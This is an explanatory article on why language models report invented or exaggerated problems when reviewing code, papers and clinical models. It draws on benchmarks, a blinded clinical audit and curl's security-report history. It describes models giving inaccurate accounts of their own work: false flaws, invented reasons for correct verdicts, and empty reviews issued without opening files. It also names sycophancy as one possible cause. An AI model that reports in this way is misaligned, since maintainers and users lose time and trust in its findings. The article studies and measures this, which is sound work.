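# Why AI models report problems that are not there when asked to find some

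## What counts as an invented problem, and how is it measured?

People now often use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to review code, criticise papers and check the output of other models. Many of the problems these models report are real, but some are invented. An invented problem is a reported flaw that the examined work does not have. Over-reporting is the wider tendency to report more problems than the work contains or the evidence supports.

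Here is a small function in the programming language Python. Its job is to count the negative numbers in a list.

```python
def count_negatives(numbers):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        if numbers[i] < 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

The function is correct. A made-up but typical report on it might read: "High severity: off-by-one error. The loop runs one step past the end of the list and will crash. Change the limit to len(numbers) - 1." But in Python, `range(n)` stops at n − 1, so the loop visits every number exactly once. Applying the suggested fix would break the function by making it skip the last number.

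In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met its description. They then sorted the 4,190 explanations the models gave for rejecting correct code. About 13% alleged a boundary error of the kind above, and 48% called the logic wrong in general terms, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. Another 14% faulted the code for breaking a requirement that nobody had stated, and 12% misread the requirement. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind current ones, so the shares may have changed since.

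### Kinds of bad report

The simplest kind of invented problem is a reported flaw that does not exist, and it can arise in several ways. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) describes a hand check of cases in which eight older models rejected code that had passed its tests. In about a third, the model criticised statements that did not appear in the code or complained that the code lacked something it had, and in 19% it misunderstood a statement that was there. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) recounts a report to the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, about a function that curl did not contain. Security reports can also be wrong about the code's surroundings. Of 16 false reports that *Beyond Code Reasoning* (2026) traces to their causes, eight came from errors about trust boundaries, the lines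 between what a system can trust and what it cannot. Six came from misread code and two from a misread specification.

A model can also describe code accurately but be wrong to call the behavior a flaw. Suppose the documentation of `count_negatives` warns that the list must hold only numbers. A report that the function crashes on text would then be accurate, but the crash would not be a bug. Three of the five curl vulnerabilities that the AI model Mythos reported were of this sort, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

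Other complaints are trivial, such as that a loop would fit on one line or a variable could have a better name. Jin and Chen found that only a small fraction of the reasons for rejecting correct code concerned style or speed. But they had asked whether the code met its requirement, which leaves little room for such objections. An open-ended request for a review probably produces more of them. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, report that engineers who use AI reviewers on live projects find that noisy comments hinder their work.

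Sometimes a model reports a real flaw but exaggerates its severity. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) presents a system in which copies of a model act as specialised sceptics and look for limitations that a scientific paper doesn't acknowledge. In the final step, a model reviewed 908 of their claims and lowered the severity of 155 (17%).

An invented problem is hardest to notice when the verdict is right but the reason is wrong. Suppose the function had used `<= 0` and so counted zeros as negative. A model that rejected it because of the imaginary off-by-one error would be right to reject it, and a scorer who looked only at verdicts would record a success. Jin and Chen also checked explanations. When GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy code, its explanation matched the recorded symptom in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the task set, but matched the recorded type of bug in only 58% to 71%. The second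 measure seems harsh. In their example, a loop stops when a number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model identified that condition and gave the correct one, but its explanation didn't count as a match because it described the fault as missing logic, while the answer key listed it as a wrong value.

A reported problem is invented if the flaw does not exist, the reason given for it is false, or the behaviour it describes is documented. Trivial complaints and exaggerated severity are based on something real, so they count only as over-reporting.

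### Hits, false alarms and precision

Researchers test models on items whose condition they already know. They put an error into some items (a planted flaw) and include others that they believe to be sound (clean controls). The hit rate, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of flawed items that the model flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the model flags. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real. A null report, the answer "nothing found", is correct on a clean control and a miss on a flawed item. Some papers reverse the positive and negative labels. Jin and Chen, for example, treat "the code is correct" as the positive answer, so a false alarm appears in their tables as a false negative.

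A reviewer can do well on one measure and badly on another. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code found 40 of 50 known memory leaks, a hit rate of 80%, but issued 100 warnings, a precision of 40%. Pereira and colleagues saw the opposite with the commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist, which caught only 8% of the known defects, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful.

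Precision depends on how common flaws are, as well as on the model. For example, a model might check 1,000 functions, of which 50 are faulty, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. It would flag 45 of the faulty functions and 285 of the 950 sound ones, so only 45 of its 330 reports would be real, a precision of 14%. With the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 3%, it would flag only about 28 sound functions, and precision would rise to 61%.

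For the same reason, many tests show higher precision than everyday use would. Half the tasks in Jin and Chen's sets contain buggy code. If 500 of the 1,000 functions were faulty, the model with the 30% false-alarm rate would produce 450 true reports and 150 false ones, so its precision would be 75% instead of 14%.

### Threshold and discrimination

A model's error rates depend on its reporting threshold and its discrimination. The reporting threshold is how strong the signs of a flaw must be before the model reports one. Discrimination is how well the model tells flawed work from sound work, whatever its threshold. Telling the model to report problems less readily may only raise its threshold, which reduces hits as well as false alarms. With better discrimination, the model can get more hits without more false alarms.

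Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, puts numbers on both. It pictures each item as giving off some amount of evidence of a flaw. Flawed items give off more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the observer reports everything above a cut-off. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas, with H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate:

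d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the center of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Discrimination (also called "sensitivity") is d′, and the threshold (the "criterion") is c. A negative c means the model leans toward reporting a problem. The formulas assume that the evidence from sound and flawed items follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true for real models.

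In the worked example, a 90% hit rate with 30% false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.8. In the first three rows below, d′ stays the same and only the threshold changes. The last row has the same 90% hit rate but better discrimination.

| Model | d′ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 1.8 | 97% | 53% | about 48 | about 503 | 9% |
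| Middle threshold | 1.8 | 90% | 30% | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| High threshold | 1.8 | 47% | 3% | about 23 | about 28 | 45% |
| Better discrimination | 3.2 | 90% | 3% | 45 | about 28 | 61% |

A user who reduces false alarms to 3% only by making the model more cautious loses about half of the real bugs. Avoiding that loss requires a model that is better at distinguishing real bugs from invented ones.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models would accept or reject restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's criteria or violated exactly one. The recommendation and the evidence stayed fixed, while an attached account of how carefully an assistant had supposedly checked its choice varied. When a detailed account replaced no account, false alarms on sound recommendations rose from 39% to 60%, while the hit rate stayed at 99% or above and d′ went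 from 2.4 to 2.7. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, mostly because the models lowered their threshold for rejecting a recommendation, not because they became worse at telling sound ones from flawed ones. With hit rates this close to 100%, however, the estimate of d′ depends on a handful of missed errors. The shift also came mainly from three open-weight models, and the two Anthropic models moved much less.

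Chen and colleagues also separately counted "right-reason hits", rejections that name the criterion actually violated. About 98% of hits met this standard, but the test was about as easy as such tests get because the evidence against each bad recommendation was always in plain view.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account removes 7 misses and adds 105 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss does at least fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm, which might be true of a security hole in a bank's software but plainly isn't true of a typo in a restaurant guide.

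### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can tell about a piece of work and what a given request gets it to report. A model can report less than it can tell. For example, when asked only whether a function is readable, it may not mention a crash it would have named if asked about crashes. It can also report more than it can tell, so if someone demands five bugs in a function that has one, it may well list five, including four it has no grounds for.

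This gap includes only invented problems that a model reports or leaves out depending on the request, while its understanding of the work stays the same. A model that misjudges where `range(n)` stops will report the off-by-one error however the request is worded, because its discrimination is at fault. Finding a gap doesn't establish its cause, which might be sycophancy (a tendency to say what the user seems to want rather than what is true) or something more innocent.

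In the restaurant experiment, the model reported problems that its evidence did not support. In half of the trials, Chen and colleagues hid which restaurant each customer review described. The model explained about 60% of its false rejections in those trials by saying that it could not connect the evidence to the restaurant. The honest answer was "I can't tell", but the request allowed only accept or reject. When the reviews included the restaurants' names, the model stopped giving that explanation, and false rejections fell from 592 to 342. In about half of those 342, the model treated a criterion that no review had confirmed as one that the restaurant had failed.

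Training also shapes how readily a model reports problems. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly refine it with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Human raters can't score millions of answers, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' scores, and use those predictions in training. If the scoring rule rewards every real flaw the model finds but doesn't penalize false alarms, training favors a low threshold for reporting, even if the model gets no better at telling real flaws from invented ones.

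### When the answer key is wrong

All of these measures depend on knowing which items are flawed, and often nobody knows for certain. A control item treated as clean may have a flaw that nobody has found. Jin and Chen concede that the tests used to label programs "correct" can be incomplete, and that a reference solution may reflect only one of several reasonable readings of the task. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* reports a few cases in which a model correctly rejected code that had passed its tests.

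The opposite error, where the answer key omits a valid complaint, is probably more common in open-ended review. Pereira and colleagues label one known defect in each of 174 code changes. A reviewer that finds a different real defect gets no credit for it, so they also score usefulness. But usefulness is subjective. When three expert developers independently labelled 60 review comments, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement.

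*Tree-of-Concerns* shows how much the measured error rate can depend on what counts as an invented problem. Its answer key consists of limitations that peer reviewers or later papers had raised, and against that key the system's precision on 100 papers was 40%. *Tree-of-Concerns* then sorted by hand 100 of the outputs that matched nothing in the key. Forty were real limitations described more narrowly than in the key, for example one missing experiment where the key listed too few experiments overall. Another 27 were plausible limitations that no reviewer had mentioned. Twenty repeated something the paper already admitted, much like documented behaviour reported as a bug. Only 13 were factually wrong, with invented statistics or claims that comparisons were missing when the paper included them.

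On this count, 67 of the 100 apparent false positives were not strictly errors. If that share held for all the unmatched outputs, precision would be roughly 80%, twice the official figure. But the researchers were judging their own system, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the result, especially for the 27 "plausible" limitations, which they had no outside record to check against. The true figure could be anywhere between 40% and 80%. Two independent evaluators had audited a sample of the answer key, but nobody outside the team checked these 100 outputs.

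## How often do models report problems that are not there?

The rate depends heavily on what counts as a problem. Two sets of results from November 2026 covered medical prediction models and curl. In the first, 15% of the problems that AI models reported did not exist, and 60% fell short of the standard set by the people checking them. In the second, the figures were 9% and 89%. Most of the gap between the lower and higher figures consists of real but minor irregularities that the models presented as faults worth correcting.

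### A blinded audit with clean controls

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk from facts such as age and blood pressure. Its users often can't see how it works, only what it predicts. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could find the faults in such models just by feeding them imaginary patients and studying the predictions.

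The researchers trained eight prediction models on records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. They used these eight as clean controls and made three flawed copies of each, 24 in all. One copy predicted too low a risk for a particular group of patients, such as women with a certain loss of vision. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that being older, for example, lowered the predicted risk. The third had a sudden jump at an arbitrary point, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159. Two thirds of the flaws were large, shifting the log-odds (the scale on which these models add up risk) by 1.0, which multiplies or divides the odds of a bad outcome by about 2.7.

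GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions. The prompt named the three kinds of problem but did not mention that anyone had planted any. It defined a problem as something a careful clinical reviewer would want corrected before the model was used, and it allowed an empty list. A program judged the answers by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed before the first run.

The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. In the 69 successful runs, the auditor listed a median of four problems, and it put the planted flaw first in 68 of those runs.

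On the clean models, 21 of 24 runs also listed at least one problem. The lists were longer, with a mean of 17.3 problems against 10.0 for the flawed models. Perhaps an auditor that finds no large flaw lists whatever irregularities it can find instead, but the study wasn't designed to test that. The top item was also much less reliable than on the flawed models, where it was almost always right. It passed the check in only 6 runs, and in 11, about half, the program could not find the alleged problem in the model at all. A user with an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether it has a serious flaw, and so doesn't know which of these rates applies.

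Not everything on those lists should be counted as invented, because the clean models were trained on data from real patients and had natural bumps. Two of the four model types that Liu and Yang used also make predictions that move in steps by design. Across clean and flawed models, those two types averaged 19.0 and 22.5 reported problems per run, while logistic regression, which used smooth curves in this study, averaged 1.5. About four fifths of all the reported problems were steps.

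The program therefore checked each report against the model in question. To pass, a reported step or group difference had to be at least 0.25 on the log-odds scale, a change of about 28% in the odds. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% of the reports to fail. Of the 1,089 that the program could check, 655 did. They then sorted the failures:

- 412 were real on average, and at least half as large as reported, but below the 0.25 limit.
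- 79 held for at least 5% of patients but not on average.
- 164 were nowhere to be found.

The last group is the 15% mentioned above. Even that figure may be slightly too high, because some of those reports might be true of the particular imaginary patient that GPT-6 Astra tried.

The share of reported problems that did not exist varied a lot by type. It was 9% for steps, a third for group differences, and 55% for checkable claims that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction. A step is easy to verify because two predictions on either side of it are enough. Verifying that an effect contradicts medical knowledge requires averaging over many patients and knowing what effect to expect, which leaves more room for error.

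Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to do the same audit. It found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. But they knew which flaws to look for when they wrote it, and it used the same measures as the check, so this result was nearly guaranteed. The results for GPT-6 Astra are also limited, because they concern one model and one dataset, and because Liu and Yang chose the categories for failed reports after seeing the results.

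### Known vulnerabilities without clean controls

Most evaluations of security reviewers measure only whether the reviewer finds a known flaw. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested AI agents on vulnerabilities that Airbnb, where both authors work, had already confirmed and fixed. In one setting, an agent reviewed the code change that had introduced the vulnerability. In the other, it searched the code as it stood just before the fix.

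| Model | Hit rate, reviewing the change (40 cases) | Hit rate, searching the code (49 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

There were so few cases that only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on code changes is statistically reliable. GPT-5.5 also judged all three models, including itself.

The study gives no false-alarm rate because it had no code known to be free of vulnerabilities. It also gives no precision, because its answer key listed only vulnerabilities already reported, and a finding that matched none of them might still be real. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri acknowledge this and leave precision to other studies.

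Their study does show how a reviewer can go wrong by reporting too little. The prompt for reviewing changes told the agent to prefer missing a theoretical issue over making noise. When GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6 missed a vulnerability in that setting, it returned an empty list 74% of the time, and Opus 4.7 did so 90% of the time. In 12 of its 40 reviews, Opus 4.7 returned an empty list without opening any files, so those empty lists are hardly evidence that the code is sound.

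In the search setting, Sonnet 4.6 still reported findings in every case where it missed the known vulnerability, five on average. In one case, the known vulnerability exposed private messages through one part of a service, but Sonnet 4.6 instead reported missing access checks in five related parts. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri argue that a deployed scanner should behave this way. That is true if the findings are real, but they did not check this, and the findings could equally be false alarms.

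### One bug, a hundred runs

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan published an early measurement of how much a model's reports vary from run to run. He gave o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, about 3,300 lines of code from the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. They contained a memory-safety flaw he already knew about. He ran the same request 100 times.

The model found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan counted 28 false reports, so 8 of the 36 reports were correct, a precision of 22%. (The counts of 8, 66 and 28 add up to 102, possibly because some runs produced more than one report.) An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs.

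At those rates, a user could learn very little from a single run. Ten independent runs of o3 would have had about a 57% chance of finding the flaw at least once, and would have produced about three false reports.

*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that models' scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Newer models may also be more consistent. In the clinical audit, the three runs on each flawed model either all found the planted flaw or all missed it. However, neither result shows how many false reports a current model would produce on Heelan's task, and a model can raise its hit rate by reporting more problems.

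### Security reports to curl, 2025 to 2026

The curl project has kept an unusually long public record of how many reported problems turn out to be real. Stenberg, the project's founder, writes in *The pressure* that in 2026 it was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The maintainers assess every report.

Before 2025, somewhat more than 15% of submissions turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, Stenberg wrote when he announced the end of the project's bug bounty, a program that paid people for vulnerabilities they found. In May 2025 he complained, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, that he had yet to see a valid security report made with AI help. The report mentioned earlier, about a function that curl did not contain, arrived that month. Brockmeier recounts that it alleged an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3,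 a web protocol, and included fake debugger output.

Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that obvious "AI slop" made up about 20% of submissions by July 2025. Obvious slop alone can't explain the fall in the confirmed share, because even if none of it was valid, removing it would have raised that share only from about 5% to about 6%. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, who were better at hiding their use of it.

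The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Since 2019 it had paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The project also stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a platform for bounty programs. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the project soon regretted leaving and returned on 1 March, still without offering money.

Then the reports got much better. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the confirmed share at 15% to 16%, about the same as before the slop. Almost every report now involved AI, and more of the rejected ones described real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. In one week that month, the project received seven reports and confirmed one, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, noted that recent reports often concerned ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

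The higher confirmation rate did not reduce the maintainers' work. In mid-2025 the project received about two reports a week, and about 1.9 of them were not vulnerabilities. If volume had doubled to four a week by April 2026, with 15% confirmed, about 3.4 a week were not vulnerabilities. The maintainers had to read each of these closely enough to reject it, and a plausible report about a real bug takes longer to assess than obvious nonsense.

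### How much of this was the models' fault?

A rate like curl's depends on people as well as models, because in 2025 models invented flaws and people submitted them without checking. The bounty offered $500 for a minor vulnerability and up to $10,000 for a critical one. According to Brockmeier's account of Stenberg's talk at the FOSDEM conference, this was why every report was labeled "critical".

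When he asked such reporters a question, they tended to paste in a chatbot's reply. He added a form to ask whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports people stopped admitting it.

Money is probably only part of the explanation. HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise in reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties. Reports to curl dropped off after its bounty closed, but by April the volume was double that of 2025. The number that relied on AI also rose, and a larger share of reports were correct. If money had been the only cause, closing the bounty should have reduced the number of reports, and probably the number that relied on AI. The most likely reasons for the change are better models and reporters who knew how to use them. But the bounty closed in the same months that the tools improved, so the two effects can't be separated using curl's figures.

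The skill of the people using the tools matters. Engineers at the security company Aisle used their AI tools to examine curl for about a year, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) praised the findings as accurate and credited the skilled people behind them.

### What the scanners found in curl

Scans that the project agreed to receive are a better measure of the models themselves, because nobody earned a reward for each accepted report. In May 2026, curl received a report made with Anthropic's Mythos that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the maintainers accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others were the documented behaviours described earlier, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

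The same report described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* records "barely any false positives" among them. According to the report's notes, the model rechecked every finding against the source code before recording it. Rechecking can catch a misread line, but it is less likely to catch a documented limitation reported as a problem, because the code does behave as described.

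A review the following month had a similar outcome. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, listed 22 issues. About a week later, the project was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability, Stenberg (2026) reported in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

The models could also be wrong when they found nothing. On 24 August Stenberg posted that Mythos couldn't find any more problems in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Aisle then ran its own system, which had produced 29 reports by the next day. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that six published vulnerabilities followed within days. Aisle was promoting its own product, but the vulnerabilities are on public record.

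The most informative figures come from November. Anthropic had started a free scanning service whose reports go straight to maintainers without human review, as Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains. Its first message to curl announced 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
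- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs.
- 1 was completely wrong.

The last report described correct code in curl as the flaw, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability that the report warned about.

Of the scan's reports, 11% described vulnerabilities and another 80% described ordinary bugs, so 91% identified real defects. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but that the scan classified far too many problems as vulnerabilities. By comparison, about 43% of other reports to curl earlier in 2026 had described ordinary bugs. Part of the difference arose because the maintainers had recently raised their bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg wrote in October that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring, but that AI tools, like human reporters, were still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability.

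Anthropic's overall figures look much better than curl's. By 2 November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities before anyone has assessed them. Anthropic says outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% of those reviewed valid.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, questions that rate, pointing out that Anthropic had marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. The duplicates are a weak objection, since a flaw that two people find is still a flaw. The withdrawn findings could matter more, depending on why Anthropic withdrew them. A bigger limitation is that the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and the rest may be worse. The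 rate also depends on what the firms accepted as valid. If they accepted any real defect, 94% is close to the 91% from curl, and the two results hardly conflict.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

| Reports examined | Met the stated standard | Did not exist, or described documented behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical audit: 1,089 checkable problems | 40% | 15% |
| Mythos on curl, May 2026: 5 vulnerabilities | 20% | 60% |
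| Anthropic's scanner on curl, November 2026: 45 vulnerabilities | 11% | 9% |
| Anthropic's candidates: 6,376 reviewed by outside firms | 94% | 6% at most |

In the clinical audit and the November scan, most of the rejected reports described something real. *Tree-of-Concerns* found much the same with scientific papers, where only 13 of 100 apparent false positives were factually wrong. These models seem better at noticing irregularities than at judging whether they matter. Mythos's five vulnerabilities are an exception, but that is a very small sample.

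Averaging these percentages would be meaningless. The clinical audit counted every item on long lists, many of them tiny steps, while the curl maintainers judged whole reports. The standards for judging also differ, and they can change. On 9 November VulnCheck counted six confirmed vulnerabilities among the scanner's first 34 published reports, but nine days later Stenberg counted five among all 45, so the maintainers had apparently changed their minds about at least one. The work under review differs even more. Years of audits have left few serious flaws in curl, which lowers any scanner's precision, as the base-rate arithmetic above shows. In the clinical audit, three quarters of the runs had a planted flaw to find, usually a large one.

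The clinical audit included clean controls, so it can show how often a model reports a problem in sound work. This happened in 21 of 24 runs, which is a high rate, even though the request explicitly allowed an empty list. Jin and Chen also measured this using correct programs, but their result depended heavily on the wording of the request.

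## Does the wording of the request change what is reported?

The wording does change what models report, often by a wide margin. Jin and Chen showed each model the same programs and task descriptions under three different requests. In one, they asked only for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the code met its description. In another, they also asked for a short explanation. In the longest, they asked for the verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

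On HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python exercises, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it had to give only a verdict. It rejected 58.5% when it also had to explain the verdict, and 73.2% when it had to supply a fix as well. Meanwhile, the share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero.

The table gives the HumanEval results for all five models. In each cell, the first figure is the share of correct programs rejected and the second is the share of buggy programs accepted.

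| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% / 2% | 59% / 0% | 73% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% / 2% | 34% / 1% | 36% / 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% / 9% | 23% / 7% | 34% / 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% / 17% | 87% / 7% | 84% / 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% / 7% | 31% / 15% | 49% / 5% |

Claude's false alarms rose much less than GPT-4o's. Gemini and Mistral rejected slightly fewer correct programs when they had to explain their verdicts, and Mistral also accepted twice as many buggy ones. So asking for an explanation doesn't always make a model stricter. The effect was more consistent when the request also asked for a fix. On all three of Jin and Chen's task sets, every model rejected more correct programs under this longest request than under the shortest.

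On HumanEval, the longest request made GPT-4o accept 4 fewer buggy programs but reject 77 additional correct ones, or about 19 correct programs rejected for each additional buggy one caught.

### Why would asking for an explanation matter?

In this experiment, GPT-4o gave its verdict before its explanation. Models often reason better when they write out their steps, but GPT-4o writes its answer in order, so the explanation can't have changed the verdict. The request for an explanation must have caused the difference in verdicts.

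Jin and Chen found 61 cases in which GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict. In 93% of them, GPT-4o rejected the code and then described it as correct. Gemini mostly did the opposite, accepting code and then listing faults in it.

This may be because the longest request asks for an explanation and a fix only after a "no". A "yes" leaves two of the three steps empty, which a model trained to give complete answers may avoid. This is a guess, but an earlier experiment suggests that the length of the request isn't the cause. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tried a request with several steps but no fix. The model had to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code did, and compare the two point by point. GPT-4o rejected only 15% of the correct HumanEval programs with this request,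 compared with 48% when asked only for a verdict. Across three models and three task sets, the request reduced false alarms in seven of nine comparisons. But the experiment included no buggy programs, so the request may have made the models more lenient.

The absolute rates also differ considerably between the two experiments. On the same exercises, GPT-4o rejected 48%, 78% and 89% of correct programs under the three original requests in the 2025 paper, but 26%, 59% and 73% in the 2026 paper. The requests rank in the same order in both papers, and that ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

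### What the models objected to

Jin and Chen sorted the models' explanations for rejecting correct code into twelve categories. The function `count_negatives`, shown earlier, can illustrate several of them. Suppose its description is "count the negative numbers in a list". These objections are made up, but each fits one of the categories:

- "It should count repeated values only once." This adds a requirement, since the description doesn't mention repeats.
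- "It will crash if an entry is missing." This imagines a runtime error, since nothing suggests that entries could be missing.
- "It does not handle an empty list." This is excessive worry about an edge case. With an empty list, the loop never runs and the function correctly returns 0.
- "It cannot read numbers stored as text." This assumes a type of input that the description doesn't mention.

Imagined crashes, edge cases and assumed types, together with all the other small categories, made up only about 13% of the explanations. The general claims of faulty logic described earlier were much more common.

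Some rejections may have been reasonable. A description such as "remove duplicates from a list" doesn't say whether to keep one copy of a repeated value or none. A model that rejects code for choosing one reading is wrong only if the other reading is implausible. But GPT-4o rejected 43 correct programs under the shortest request and 120 under the longest, and vagueness alone can't explain the difference, because the descriptions were the same under all three requests. Vagueness and the wording of the request could explain it together. As Jin and Chen acknowledge, a request for an explanation and a fix may imply that the user wants a stricter review that also covers good practice.

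The experiments tested only one wording of each request, and all five models are now more than a year old. The clinical audit described above shows that GPT-6 Astra still over-reports, but the audit used a single wording, so it can't show whether asking for a fix would make this worse.

### Changing the context and keeping the code

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on security flaws. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts. They also used about 2,200 vulnerable Python and Java functions. They varied only the text around the code. Each kind of context had a reassuring and an alarming version, and the table gives an example pair for each.

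| What varied | Reassuring version | Alarming version | Average susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of the task | Check that the code complies with guidelines for secure coding | Look for "potential violations" of those guidelines | 33.2% |
| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked it vulnerable | 23.5% |
| Author | A principal security engineer, formerly at Google's Project Zero | A newly hired junior developer | 18.4% |

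Susceptibility here is the difference between a model's hit rates under the reassuring and alarming versions of the request, divided by its hit rate under a neutral request. If a model finds 60% of the flaws under a neutral request and its hit rates under the other two versions differ by 20 points, its susceptibility is 33%.

On the C and C++ functions, asking for potential violations raised the hit rate by 16 points on average over the neutral request, while asking the model to verify compliance lowered it by about 4. Telling the model that recognising safe code prevents delays from false alarms lowered the hit rate by 25 points. Warning it that a missed vulnerability could lead to a breach changed the rate by less than one point, perhaps because any security review already implies that risk.

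Extra hits came with extra false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues plotted the change in hit rate against the change in false-alarm rate for 48 combinations of model and context. The slope of the fitted line was 0.994, so a context that raised hits by 10 points typically raised false alarms by about 10 points too. Precision stayed close to 50% throughout. The context changed how readily a model called code vulnerable (its threshold) but not how well it told vulnerable code from safe code (its discrimination).

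That is probably right, but this test could hardly have come out otherwise. Half the C and C++ functions were vulnerable, so a model that flagged them at random would also have had a precision of 50%. The models could barely tell a vulnerable function from its harmless counterpart, so any wording that made them flag more vulnerable functions had to make them flag about as many more harmless ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a change of wording doesn't give a model an ability it lacked, but weak evidence about how wording affects a model that can do the task.

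Jin and Chen's exercises help here because they were easier. By the formulas given earlier, Claude's d′ on HumanEval was about 2.6 when it gave only a verdict and 2.9 under the longest request, but the difference rests on just three buggy programs. Gemini's d′ was 2.0 under both requests. GPT-4o's can't be calculated for the longest request because it missed no bugs. But if its discrimination had stayed the same while its false alarms rose to 73%, we would expect it to miss only about 0.1 of the 164 buggy programs. A lower threshold alone is enough to explain its perfect hit rate, so that rate is not evidence of a better review.

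### Right verdicts with invented reasons

If context changes only the threshold for calling code vulnerable, a model may switch its verdict to "vulnerable" without finding anything new, but it still has to give a reason. Shahriar and colleagues checked nine vulnerable functions that GPT-5.2 had called safe both under the neutral request and when the request described the author as a junior developer. The model flagged all nine when the author was described as a senior security engineer. It named the actual flaw in only two of them. Its explanations were partly right for two more and clearly wrong for the other five.

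One of the nine functions could crash if its input contained two attributes with the same name. Under the neutral request, GPT-5.2 called the function safe and noted that it "uses pointers to stable elements". With the senior engineer as author, GPT-5.2 reported a possible dangling pointer (a reference to memory the program no longer holds). The function had no dangling pointer, and the new explanation contradicted the model's earlier description of the same pointers.

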